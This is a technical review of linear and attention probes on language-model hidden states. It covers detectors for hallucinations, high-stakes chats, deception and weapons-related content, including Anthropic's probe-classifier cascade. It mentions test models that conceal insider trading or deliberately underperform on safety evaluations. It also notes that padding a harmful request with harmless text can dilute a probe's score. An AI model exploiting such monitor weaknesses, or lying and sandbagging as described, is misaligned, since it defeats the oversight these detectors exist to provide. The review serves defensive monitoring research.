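Suppose a model makes errors at random, averaging one per 100 tokens. A 50-token answer is error-free 61% of the time, so response labels divide the data fairly evenly. A 1,000-token answer has ten errors on average and is error-free about once in 22,000 answers. In a training set of a thousand such answers, every label would almost certainly be 1, meaning the answer contains an error. A detector could then reach a low loss by giving every answer a high score, without learning which tokens are wrong. The training set would also lack error-free answers, which are the ones whose labels hold for every token.

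The LongFact labels are very different from this for the larger models. Only 3.6% of the 70B model's training answers are labeled as hallucinated, although the training answers average almost 1,000 tokens. Prasad, Watts and colleagues found about 15 unsupported entities in an average long answer from Gemma-3-12B. Even at a tenth of that rate, 78% of answers would contain at least one if errors fell at random. The 70B model may well be more accurate, and the prompts differ, but it is hard to believe that 96% of its long answers are free of errors.

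GPT-5 mini labeled each LongFact answer without a reference answer or a search tool. When rechecking rejected answers, it had to decide whether the answer was correct, and a judge can reasonably accept a long answer with one wrong date. The model agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 short answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Fujikawa and Sato caution that this figure does not establish the accuracy of the LongFact labels.

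If the labels record whether an answer is broadly right, they break the multiple-instance assumption, because answers labelled as right contain false tokens. Training would then lower the probe's scores on ordinary invented details in those answers and raise its scores on whatever leads a judge to reject an answer. The resulting probe could still be good at filtering out bad answers, but it would be poor at marking errors within them.

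The 8B model, by contrast, is a base model that was not trained to follow instructions, and 872 of its 956 training answers count as hallucinated. Its detectors nevertheless had the highest AUCs of the three models, and the mean (0.851) nearly matched the maximum (0.861). Averaging dilutes faults much less when they fill an answer, so these detectors may recognise poor answers in general rather than single errors.

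Shorter bags are an obvious remedy. If errors occur at a rate of one per 100 tokens, splitting a 1,000-token answer into twenty 50-token passages gives about eight faulty passages and twelve sound ones, and a judge can check each passage more carefully. Niu and colleagues suggest labelling summaries sentence by sentence. This takes more work than labelling whole responses, but the annotator doesn't have to mark where an error begins and ends, which Obeso and colleagues' entity labels required.

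### Do the highest-scoring tokens mark the error?

Training on one label per response doesn't push a detector to score the wrong words above other tokens that also indicate a wrong answer. In the Curie sentence, the final full stop comes after "1871", so its hidden state may carry information that the sentence is false. The loss would be equally low whether the network gave a score of 1 to the full stop or to "71", but highlighting the full stop wouldn't help a reader find the error. This could happen in practice, since the last-token probe in the table reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89 on short answers from a position that usually holds no part of the error.

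The signal can also appear before the error does. For Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Bar-Shalom and colleagues got a higher AUC from the first token of the answer (0.83) than from the last (0.78). The first token usually comes before the mistake, so the probe may be detecting that the model lacks the information needed to answer, which predicts an error without locating it.

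The top tokens may also cover only the start of an error. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds that the first token of a hallucinated span in RAGTruth carries a stronger signal than later ones. A detector that needs only a few high scores per answer would therefore tend to mark where errors begin. These marks are enough for a fact-checker, as with detector D in the previous section.

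The published evidence on this question consists mostly of examples. Niu and colleagues show one faulty answer, where the top two tokens fall on the erroneous words, and one sound answer, where they fall on the corresponding words. Fujikawa and Sato leave localisation to future work. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a multiple-instance version of a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, on the tokens of true and false statements. It did better than a version trained on last tokens for nearly all models and data sets. The paper prints the token scores under the words of sample statements but doesn't count how often they fall in the right place.

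*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of classifier and fixes in advance where positive tokens can be. After a first round of training, it keeps a token as a positive example only if it is one of the last two in the statement. This makes sense for short statements whose final words make them true or false, but it can't work for a long answer with errors in the middle.

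Furumai and colleagues came closest to measuring how well a method trained only on response labels can score tokens. They ranked RAGTruth's tokens with RAGLens, which learns from response labels, and it did far better than chance. But they first had to adapt RAGLens to score tokens, so the result doesn't show how well training on response labels works by itself.

RAGTruth would allow a direct test, because it has both response labels and marked spans. Someone could train HaMI on the response labels alone and count how often the highest-scoring token of a faulty answer lies inside a marked span. A random token from a faulty answer would do so about 13% of the time, based on the same estimate that seven in eight copied labels are wrong. The test could also count how often the highest-scoring token is the last one.

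## High-stakes conversations and deception, where evidence is spread across the text

Looking for the highest-scoring token suits problems located at a particular point in the answer, but some properties belong to the text as a whole. McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if its context suggests that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, as when someone asks a general chatbot for medical or investment advice. No single word makes a conversation high-stakes in the way that a wrong year makes a sentence false, and a deceptive reply can consist entirely of ordinary words.

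### Six rules on the same conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic data from GPT-4o. When they asked for examples directly, the model conveyed the stakes through a few telltale words, so they had it invent situations first and then write user messages for each in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. They dropped examples that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes or below 8 for confidence. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor".

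The six test sets look quite different from this training data. They contain real chats with an assistant, medical transcriptions, dialogues between doctors and patients, texts on mental health, hostile prompts, and synthetic conversations in which a model calls tools. GPT-4o also labelled these, and McKenzie and colleagues again discarded the unclear cases and balanced each set so that half its examples are high-stakes. Real traffic includes unclear cases, so performance there would probably be lower.

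The study compared six rules for turning token scores into one score for the whole text: the mean, the maximum, the last token, the maximum of rolling means, the softmax-weighted mean and the attention-weighted mean. For each rule, it trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states, applying the rule during training, and repeated this with three random seeds.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them. The attention probe had the highest average AUC on the development data, above 0.95, but the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the test sets, where the best probes averaged above 0.91. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The maximum and the max of rolling means also did worse than the best probes, except on the doctor-patient dialogues (only 86 test examples), where they nearly matched them.

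McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on every token, and that only the three leading rules use all the tokens. The maximum uses only the highest-scoring token, which may be enough in medical dialogues where particular words determine the stakes.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and high stakes raise every score by 0.3. The mean of the 400 scores has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the increase of 0.3 is six standard deviations and the mean's AUC is almost 1. The maximum also rises by 0.3, but its standard deviation is about 0.4, so its AUC is about 0.73.

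The same assumptions give an AUC of about 0.99 for the highest of ten separate 40-token averages, so spread-out evidence doesn't fully explain why the max of rolling means performed worse. One possible reason is that scores in real text are correlated, and a harmless conversation can contain a whole passage that sounds alarming. Training with a maximum might also hurt, because it adjusts the probe through only one token or window per conversation. The choice of layer may matter too. McKenzie and colleagues chose it by cross-validating an early version of the probe, and their layer sweep used the mean, so the layer may not suit the maximum. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

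### Where a weighted average goes wrong

The attention probe learns which tokens to weight, but it can learn the wrong ones. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts to find where it fails. A prompt from a user who had picked up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" got a high score, and deleting the word "emergency" lowered it. A request for "responsible money laundering" got too low a score.

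In one example, the word "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. A request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, followed by a request for instructions on harassing people in the street, also scored too low, because the dangerous part is a small share of the text and the harmless part pulls the average down. An attacker could exploit this by padding a request with harmless text.

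### Recall when false alarms must be rare

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model baseline caught 55%. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 430 of them along with 990 ordinary ones, so about 30% of its flags would be correct, compared with 36% for the baseline. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could serve as the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects users.

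They propose using the probe as a first filter instead, since a false alarm then wastes only some computation. In their two-stage system, the probe scores every conversation, and a language model rechecks a fraction of them, those with scores closest to the median. The final score for a rechecked conversation is the average of the probe's score and the language model's. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, rechecking 40% of the conversations gave the same AUC as running that model on all of them.

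The median score is a reasonable estimate of where the probe is least certain only because half of each test set is high-stakes. If 1% of traffic were high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary one with a confidently low score, and the system would send the wrong cases to the expensive model. An operator would have to route by distance from a calibrated threshold instead.

Labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run help a great deal. Adding as few as 32 conversations from the same source as the test data clearly improved the probes, and with more they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest baseline. The fine-tuned baselines didn't get this extra data, so comparisons with them favour the probes.

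### Deception, token by token

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, applied the averaging approach to lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. According to Bajwa and Poesio, who reuse the training design, a system prompt tells the model that it is either an honest or a deceptive assistant, and a user then asks for a fact. The assistant's reply is the start of a true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", cut off while it could still turn out true or false. The probe is applied only to the reply's tokens, which are the same in both versions, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the system prompt.

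Every token gets the label of the whole reply. These copied labels were mostly wrong for RAGTruth's hallucinations, but they are reasonable here because the instruction to deceive applies to the entire reply. Each token's score is a noisy estimate of the reply's label, so averaging the scores reduces the noise.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe with logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states after layer 22 of 80. The original tests included a model that conceals insider trading, a model that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations, and Roleplaying, a set of 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio cite an AUC of 0.964 on Roleplaying. They also report that logistic regression was the best of several kinds of probe at telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations, but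 that the probes performed more similarly at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

Bajwa and Poesio then tested the design on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. AI Liar has 54 examples in which the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the system prompt differs. On this set, all but one of their probes had an AUC above 0.95. On Roleplaying, where the scenario stays the same and the reply differs, the best probe reached 0.706. They suggest that the probe transfers when deception comes from the context, as in its training data, and performs worse when the deception is in the reply's claims.

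They attribute the gap between 0.706 and 0.964 in deception detection to model size. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues made the same comparison for high-stakes detection and got 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The deception gap is about nine times as large, and the two pipelines also differ in layer and numerical precision.

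### The position of the evidence

Bajwa and Poesio trained the same kinds of probe for three behaviours, which makes it easier to see when averaging helps. For high-stakes conversations, they tested on the real chats that McKenzie and colleagues used. Logistic regression with averaged scores had an AUC of 0.774, the attention probe 0.755, and the two last-token probes about 0.69. The larger study found the same order.

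Bajwa and Poesio removed the chat template tokens, which separate turns, before averaging. These tokens made up 53% of a training example and were identical in both classes, so they diluted the signal. McKenzie and colleagues kept the template tokens, and their mean probe was still among the best. Anyone who reports a "mean probe" therefore has to say which tokens were averaged.

For sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the ranking of the probes reversed. The replies all follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", and only the last word or two show whether the assistant agreed. Out of distribution, the probe that read the last token did best (0.879) and the two averaging probes did worst. The attention probe stayed competitive, and in one example put 38% of its weight on the decisive word.

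The deception results also depend on how the probe's direction was fitted. Over both deception test sets together, logistic regression reached 0.722 with averaging and 0.571 on the last token, while a direction computed as the difference between class means reached 0.696 on the last token. So a ranking of rules for combining token scores found with one kind of probe may not hold for another.

Some researchers deliberately probe only the last token. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives as its reason that the model has by then fully committed to its honest or deceptive strategy. That is plausible for a short answer, but after a long one the final hidden state also has to help produce a closing phrase, and it may no longer carry a clear trace of a lie told several paragraphs earlier.

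*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests that the choice of training tokens hardly matters. Across 2,000 deception probes, the pair of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of tokens explained 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B the shares were 71.0% and 0.3%. The five token options were the first 5 tokens, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, and the chat-template tokens. None of them replaces an average with a maximum, so the study did not test that choice. It does show that a poor choice of instructions can lower performance far more than a poor choice of tokens.

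### What averaging hides

Averaging token scores dilutes a short lie in a long reply, just as it dilutes a single invented date. If each token of a 20-token lie scores +3 and each of the other 380 tokens scores −1, the mean is −0.8. An honest reply whose tone raises every token to −0.7 then ranks as more deceptive.

Reasoning models make the problem worse because they write long passages before the answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a deception probe that averages the raw logits over every response token, in both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning takes 900 tokens and the answer 100, the answer gets a tenth of the weight. That is harmless if the model plans its lie throughout the reasoning, but if it reasons openly and then misstates the result, the average mostly measures the honest reasoning.

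In most of the benchmarks, the whole reply is either deceptive or honest. A high AUC for the average token score on such data doesn't show that the same probe would catch one false sentence in a long, otherwise truthful report.

### When the rule comes after the training

In their comparison, McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe with the rule they later used to produce its verdicts. But engineers often take an existing probe and change only the rule. For example, the deception probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* scores every token of the response on Roleplaying, but only the last token on TruthfulQA, where each response is a correct or incorrect answer option. This difference may be sensible, since an answer option is often neither true nor false until it ends, but the two AUCs therefore belong to different detectors.

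Changing the rule for combining token scores after training can fail because training constrains only the combined score used in the loss. For example, if a harmless text has token logits 6, −8 and −4 and a high-stakes text has 2, 2 and 2, their means are −2 and 2, so a mean probe ranks them correctly. Their maxima are 6 and 2, so switching to the maximum ranks the harmless text higher.

Training with the mean would do little to fix this. The loss on the harmless text is only ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13, and each of the three logits gets a downward push of only 0.04. Training with the maximum would remove the stray 6, because the loss on the same text is 6.0 and the first token alone gets a push of nearly 1. A probe trained with the maximum has the opposite weakness, because its training doesn't constrain how far the other tokens' scores fall below the highest one, and those scores largely determine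 the mean.

Another problem with a direction fitted at the last token is that hidden states in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread. Suppose the last token scores +1 in true statements and −1 in false ones, but a comma halfway through scores +3 in both. The maximum is then +3 for every statement, so it can't separate true from false. Earlier tokens may also come before the words that make the statement true or false, in which case their scores can't differ between the classes.

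This mismatch may explain why the maximum did worse than the last token in every comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The table gives the AUC for two concepts, the truth of answers in TruthfulQA and the sentiment of Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. The "last token" and "maximum" columns use the same directions, fitted to last-token states, so only the scoring differs between them. The "mean" column uses directions refitted to averaged states.

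| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean, direction refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

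All six losses from using the maximum were statistically significant. The refitted mean scored within 0.016 of the last token in every comparison. It did slightly better on sentiment, which is spread over a whole review, but those gains were not significant after correction for the number of tests. It did slightly worse on truthfulness.

These losses don't show that the maximum itself is a bad rule, because the study never fitted a direction to all token positions. Another variant, which fitted the direction to averaged states and then took the maximum, was never better than the last token, but its rule didn't match its fitting either.

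### Four rules on unsafe responses

*When Do Model Internals Help?* compares four rules on text that Qwen2.5-32B generated. The probes were trained at layer 48 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels. They were tested on judging finished responses and on raising an alarm while the model was still writing. In the second task, a safe response counts as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any point.

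| Rule | AUC, finished responses | Recall / actual false positive rate, 1% target | Recall / actual false positive rate, 5% target | Recall during writing | False positive rate during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 98.6% / 19.0% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 73.7% / 2.5% | 95.4% / 10.4% | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Max of rolling means | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 96.2% / 12.2% | 91.3% | 1.7% |
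| Attention | 0.965 | 85.5% / 3.9% | 96.8% / 14.5% | 82.4% | 4.7% |

On finished responses the mean has the highest AUC, but all four rules lie within 0.017 of one another. The thresholds, which came from a calibration set, are a bigger problem, because every probe flagged at least twice the intended share of safe test responses. The mean probe has 98.6% recall but wrongly flags nearly one safe response in five. Since each rule ended up at a different false positive rate, the recall figures can't be compared directly. Qwen3Guard, a separate model with 4 billion parameters that reads the text, came much closer to its target false positive rate of 5%, at 5.6%, with a recall of 96.8%. However, it needs roughly 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe.

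The ranking of the probes changes when they run while the model is still writing, probably because they are then used differently from how they were trained. Raising an alarm at the first crossing is equivalent to taking the highest score that the rule reaches on any partial response. The newest token is always the last one in a partial response, so the last-token probe scores every token with a direction fitted only on final tokens, and the maximum is kept. That combination also lost in all six cases on truthfulness and sentiment, and here it has the lowest recall and the most false alarms.

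The running mean also changes as the text is generated. If four tokens score 3, −1, −1 and −1, the mean of the finished text is 0, but the running mean starts at 3 and could trigger an alarm on the first token. The max of rolling means avoids this problem because the highest window mean found during generation is also the highest in the finished text. The same detector can therefore be used live and on complete responses. It had the highest recall among the probes and the lowest false positive rate.

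Another experiment used this rolling probe to block responses from Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning on harmless data had partly undone the model's safety training. Without blocking, attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time. Replacing every flagged response with a refusal cut this to 4.2%, while the refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The attackers didn't adapt their prompts to the probe, and scoring the responses required a full extra forward pass through Qwen2.5-32B.

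## Sliding-window probes for harmful content in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic built its own rolling-average probe to detect whether a response helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons while Claude is still writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the probe and how it fits into a larger system of safeguards.

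Each training exchange, made up of a user's messages and the model's reply, has a single label, but the probe has to score every token as it appears. If a reply stays harmless for 500 tokens and then turns harmful, those 500 tokens are also labeled 1 (harmful). Multiple instance learning deals with the same mismatch, but the detectors in the section on response labels could use the complete answer, and this probe can't.

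One solution is to label individual tokens. *NExT-Guard* (2026) lists three streaming safeguards trained on token-level labels, including the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Cunningham and colleagues instead kept the exchange-level labels and changed the training, averaging neighbouring logits and giving some positions in the text more weight than others.

### Averaging over sixteen tokens

The probe reads all of the model's layers at once. For each token it joins the hidden states from every layer into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes a logit $z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$. Training then replaces each logit with the average over the current token and the $M-1$ tokens before it:

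$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16.$$

The loss skips the first 15 positions, which have no full window. An exchange shorter than 16 tokens gets a single prediction from all its tokens.

Suppose harmless tokens score −3 and one stray token scores +6. By itself, the stray token has a probability of 0.998 and would stop the reply. A 16-token window that contains it averages (6 − 45)/16 = −2.44, a probability of 0.08. If a harmful passage begins and each of its tokens scores +2, the average first rises above 0 at the tenth harmful token, where it is (20 − 18)/16 = 0.125. Smoothing therefore delays the alarm, a problem covered in a later section.

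Stray scores of this kind are easy to produce. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that an ordinary typo sharply changes the hidden state at the mistyped token, and that the effect fades within a few tokens. It cites an estimate that over 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical noise.

The window gives much less protection against a harmless technical name that splits into several high-scoring tokens, as the section on response length showed.

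### Weighting the loss by position

Averaging does not solve the label problem. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless words, and only one later turns harmful. The hidden states are identical at every token of the shared opening, but one exchange is labeled 1 and the other 0. Ordinary cross-entropy on these tokens is lowest when the probe gives a probability of 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

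As a forecast, 0.5 is correct, because half of the exchanges that open this way do turn harmful. Some designers want exactly that. StreamGuard, the detector in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), learns to estimate the future risk of a partial response. Its training target at an intermediate token is a risk estimated from sampled continuations, and only the last token gets the label of the finished response. Cunningham and colleagues want a low score until harm appears, and they get it by changing the loss to

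$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\phi}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\phi}},$$

where $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy, $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\phi$ is the softmax temperature, which they set to 1. Positions where the probe already sees harm get most of the weight.

The table gives the loss at three temperatures for two example exchanges. The harmful one has window averages of −3, −3, −3, 0 and 2. The harmless one has averages of −3, −3, −3, −3 and 2, where the 2 is a false alarm.

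| Exchange | All positions equal ($\phi \to \infty$) | $\phi = 1$ | Highest position only ($\phi \to 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a harmless opening | 1.99 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | 0.46 | 2.07 | 2.13 |

At a very high temperature, every position counts equally, so 92% of the loss in the harmful exchange comes from the three harmless positions at the start, and training pushes their scores up. At $\phi = 1$, those three positions share 1.7% of the weight, so scoring them as harmless adds little to the loss. As the temperature approaches 0, all the weight moves to the window with the highest average, and only that window in each exchange contributes to training.

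In the harmless exchange, the weighting makes the loss from the false alarm more than four times as large as with equal weights. This larger penalty suits a live system, where a single flag blocks everything after it. Weighting positions by the absolute value of the logit would fail, because the confident −3 scores at the start of the harmful exchange would get the most weight and training would push them up again.

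The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues also uses softmax weights, but it averages the token logits into one score for the conversation and computes one loss from that score. Anthropic's version computes a loss at each position, because in use the probe must give a verdict at each position.

Cunningham and colleagues write that tokens with negative logits get negligible weight. That is true of each token, but the weights in a long opening can add up. If the harmful exchange had 1,000 opening positions instead of three, all at −3, they would get 86% of the weight at $\phi = 1$. At −8 they would get about 4%. On long exchanges, the weighting works as intended only if the probe scores harmless text very low.

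### A moving average in use

When the probe runs on live text, the exponential moving average from the first section replaces the window. Cunningham and colleagues chose it for convenience, because the system then stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. They didn't try the moving average during training, because the window worked well and was easy to implement.

The previous section showed how badly a probe can do when its rule changes after training, but switching from the 16-token window mean to an exponential moving average is a mild change. With a weight of 0.1 on the newest token, the value He and colleagues use for their own probes, the latest 16 tokens carry 81% of the weight. The stray token scoring +6 among tokens at −3 would raise the moving average to −2.1, compared with −2.44 for the window mean.

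### Testing the window and the loss

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4. They used about a quarter of their training exchanges because using more didn't help. For labels, they used scores from a larger classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried, at Anthropic's invitation, to get harmful answers out of a protected model. The training data included no exchanges from these people. Each detector's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with a chatbot. The measure was the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a harmful reply without a flag.

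The probe without smoothing or weighting had the highest attack success rate. Smoothing or weighting alone lowered it, and the two together lowered it most, to about 1.4%. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Probes that read fewer layers always did worse than those that read all of them.

They also tried two losses built on the maximum. The first uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token, which matches a system that stops at the first flag. With this loss, training adjusts the probe only through the highest-scoring position, which can make optimisation hard. The second starts from ordinary per-token predictions and shifts gradually to the maximum, much as Obeso and colleagues raise the share of their span-max term. Neither did as well as the softmax-weighted loss with smoothing.

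Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate language models they had fine-tuned as classifiers. The probe beat the smaller one and nearly matched the larger one, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also needs far less computation. For a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, they count about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

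Two details weaken the result. A flag at any point in the reply counts as a successful defence, even if harmful text came before it, so the attack success rates may be too low, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, although all the detectors refused 0.1% of general chats.

### The probe as the first stage of a cascade

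A detector that can refuse a request must keep false alarms very rare. Anthropic's final system uses a cascade so that the probe doesn't have to meet this requirement. A detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive one. Kramár and colleagues trace the design to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, whose first layer used little compute and rejected most of the negative examples.

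The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, again built from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the combined score is −0.6, and with a threshold of 0 the system allows the answer. If the probe gives 6 instead, the combined score is 1.05, and the system refuses. The classifier can therefore correct a mistaken probe score more easily when that score is close to the threshold.

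Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe and a classifier ranked the test exchanges less similarly than two classifiers did, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave a lower attack success rate than using either alone. They chose the combination's weights on the test set, which slightly overstates its performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

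From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

The 0.05% is for the two stages together. If the probe had refused everything it escalated, it would have blocked about 110 times as many exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, explains that a first stage can tolerate this many false alarms because a wrong flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The user normally notices nothing, and the operator runs the classifier one extra time.

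The threshold for escalation can therefore be low, and it should be, because the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges, the system can catch at most 95% of them, however good the classifier is. Unlike McKenzie and colleagues' median rule, a fixed threshold also works when few exchanges are harmful.

Most of the gain was in cost. The table gives figures for Anthropic's earlier systems and for the one with the probe.

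| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade, no probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cascade without a probe refused less than the one with it, but the comparison is rough because the systems guarded different models at different times. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal figure of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for Anthropic's first system of this kind, which makes the drop look larger than it does in the table. The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade without a probe and had fewer serious failures per attempt when testers tried to break it. Anthropic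 estimates that it would add roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, whereas that summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so the share of queries wrongly refused is somewhat lower. The figure also covers only one model in one month. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of biology queries that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. Refusals may well be more common with those models.

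### False alarms from technical vocabulary

In April 2026, He and colleagues published an alternative to the probe, prompted by its trouble with scientific requests. Four of the six authors work at Anthropic, including Cunningham and Wei, who are also the joint first authors on *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

One example from He and colleagues is a novelist who wants names for fictional diseases and worries that "Neo-Ebola" sounds too close to the real virus. Anthropic's rule flags the message, but theirs doesn't. The earlier training data contained many harmless technical texts, so they attribute the false positive to how the loss combines scores. With either softmax weights or a hard maximum, a few high-scoring tokens can determine the verdict, and expert discussions share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests.

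They keep the 16-token averages but drop the weighted loss. Their rule takes the $K$ highest window averages in an exchange and computes a single loss from the mean of these:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_K} \bar z_t, \qquad L = \ell\big(y, \sigma(z_{\text{seq}})\big), \qquad K = 8,$$

where $T_K$ holds the positions of the $K$ highest averages. The idea is that several windows have to support a harmful verdict, and that in a harmless exchange even the eight most suspicious windows have to score low.

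But the windows may overlap, so one technical phrase can fill all eight places (see the section on response length). Any benefit must therefore come from the rule's effect on the probe's training.

The length of the exchanges suggests another explanation for the benefit. He and colleagues' weapons-related exchanges average about 3,000 tokens. Suppose a technical phrase in a harmless exchange raises 16 window averages to +1 while the remaining 2,969 stay at −3. With softmax weights at a temperature of 1, the 16 windows hold 23% of the weight, and the loss is 0.34. The top-eight rule uses only windows from the false alarm, so its loss is 1.31. Training with the top-eight rule therefore pushes the phrase's scores down considerably harder. If this explanation is right, the softmax rule spreads its weight too widely on long texts, which is the opposite of He and colleagues' diagnosis. Lowering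 the temperature would be an easy test, but they kept Anthropic's setting of 1.

### Penalising uneven scores

He and colleagues add a second term to the loss, for harmless exchanges only. It measures how unevenly the window averages are spread, and gives more influence to the high ones:

$$p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2), \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_t p_t \bar z_t}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad V = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

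The loss for a harmless exchange rises by $0.01\,V$. With four windows at −3 and two at +1, the weights $p_t$ are 0.18 and 0.62, the weighted mean is −0.48 and $V$ is 3.7. $V$ would be 0 if all six windows were at −3 or all six were at +1, so the term needs the main loss to keep the scores of harmless text low.

They say that this term encourages neighbouring tokens to agree, but the formula doesn't depend on the order of the windows. In effect, the term penalises high outliers wherever they are, so two high windows at opposite ends of a text add as much to it as two adjacent ones.

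The penalty excludes harmful exchanges because harm can appear in several separate places with harmless text between them. Applying the penalty to every exchange in the chemistry tests did not improve the top-eight rule, which did slightly worse on two of the three models.

### Gains on biology and chemistry

He and colleagues tested the rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Their main measure is an AUC with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as that from 1% to 10%, and a random ranking scores about 2%, compared with 50% on an ordinary AUC. The table gives the biology results, averaged over two test sets.

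| Training rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Softmax-weighted loss with variance penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| Mean of the eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Eight highest windows with variance penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

On Llama, the full method gains 16.8 points over Anthropic's loss, of which 13.5 come from the top-eight rule and 3.3 from the penalty. Ordinary AUC rises much less, from 97.4% to 98.2%. He and colleagues also report a 35.55% improvement in recall at a 1% false positive rate. This may be a difference in points, since they also state the 16.8-point gain as a percentage.

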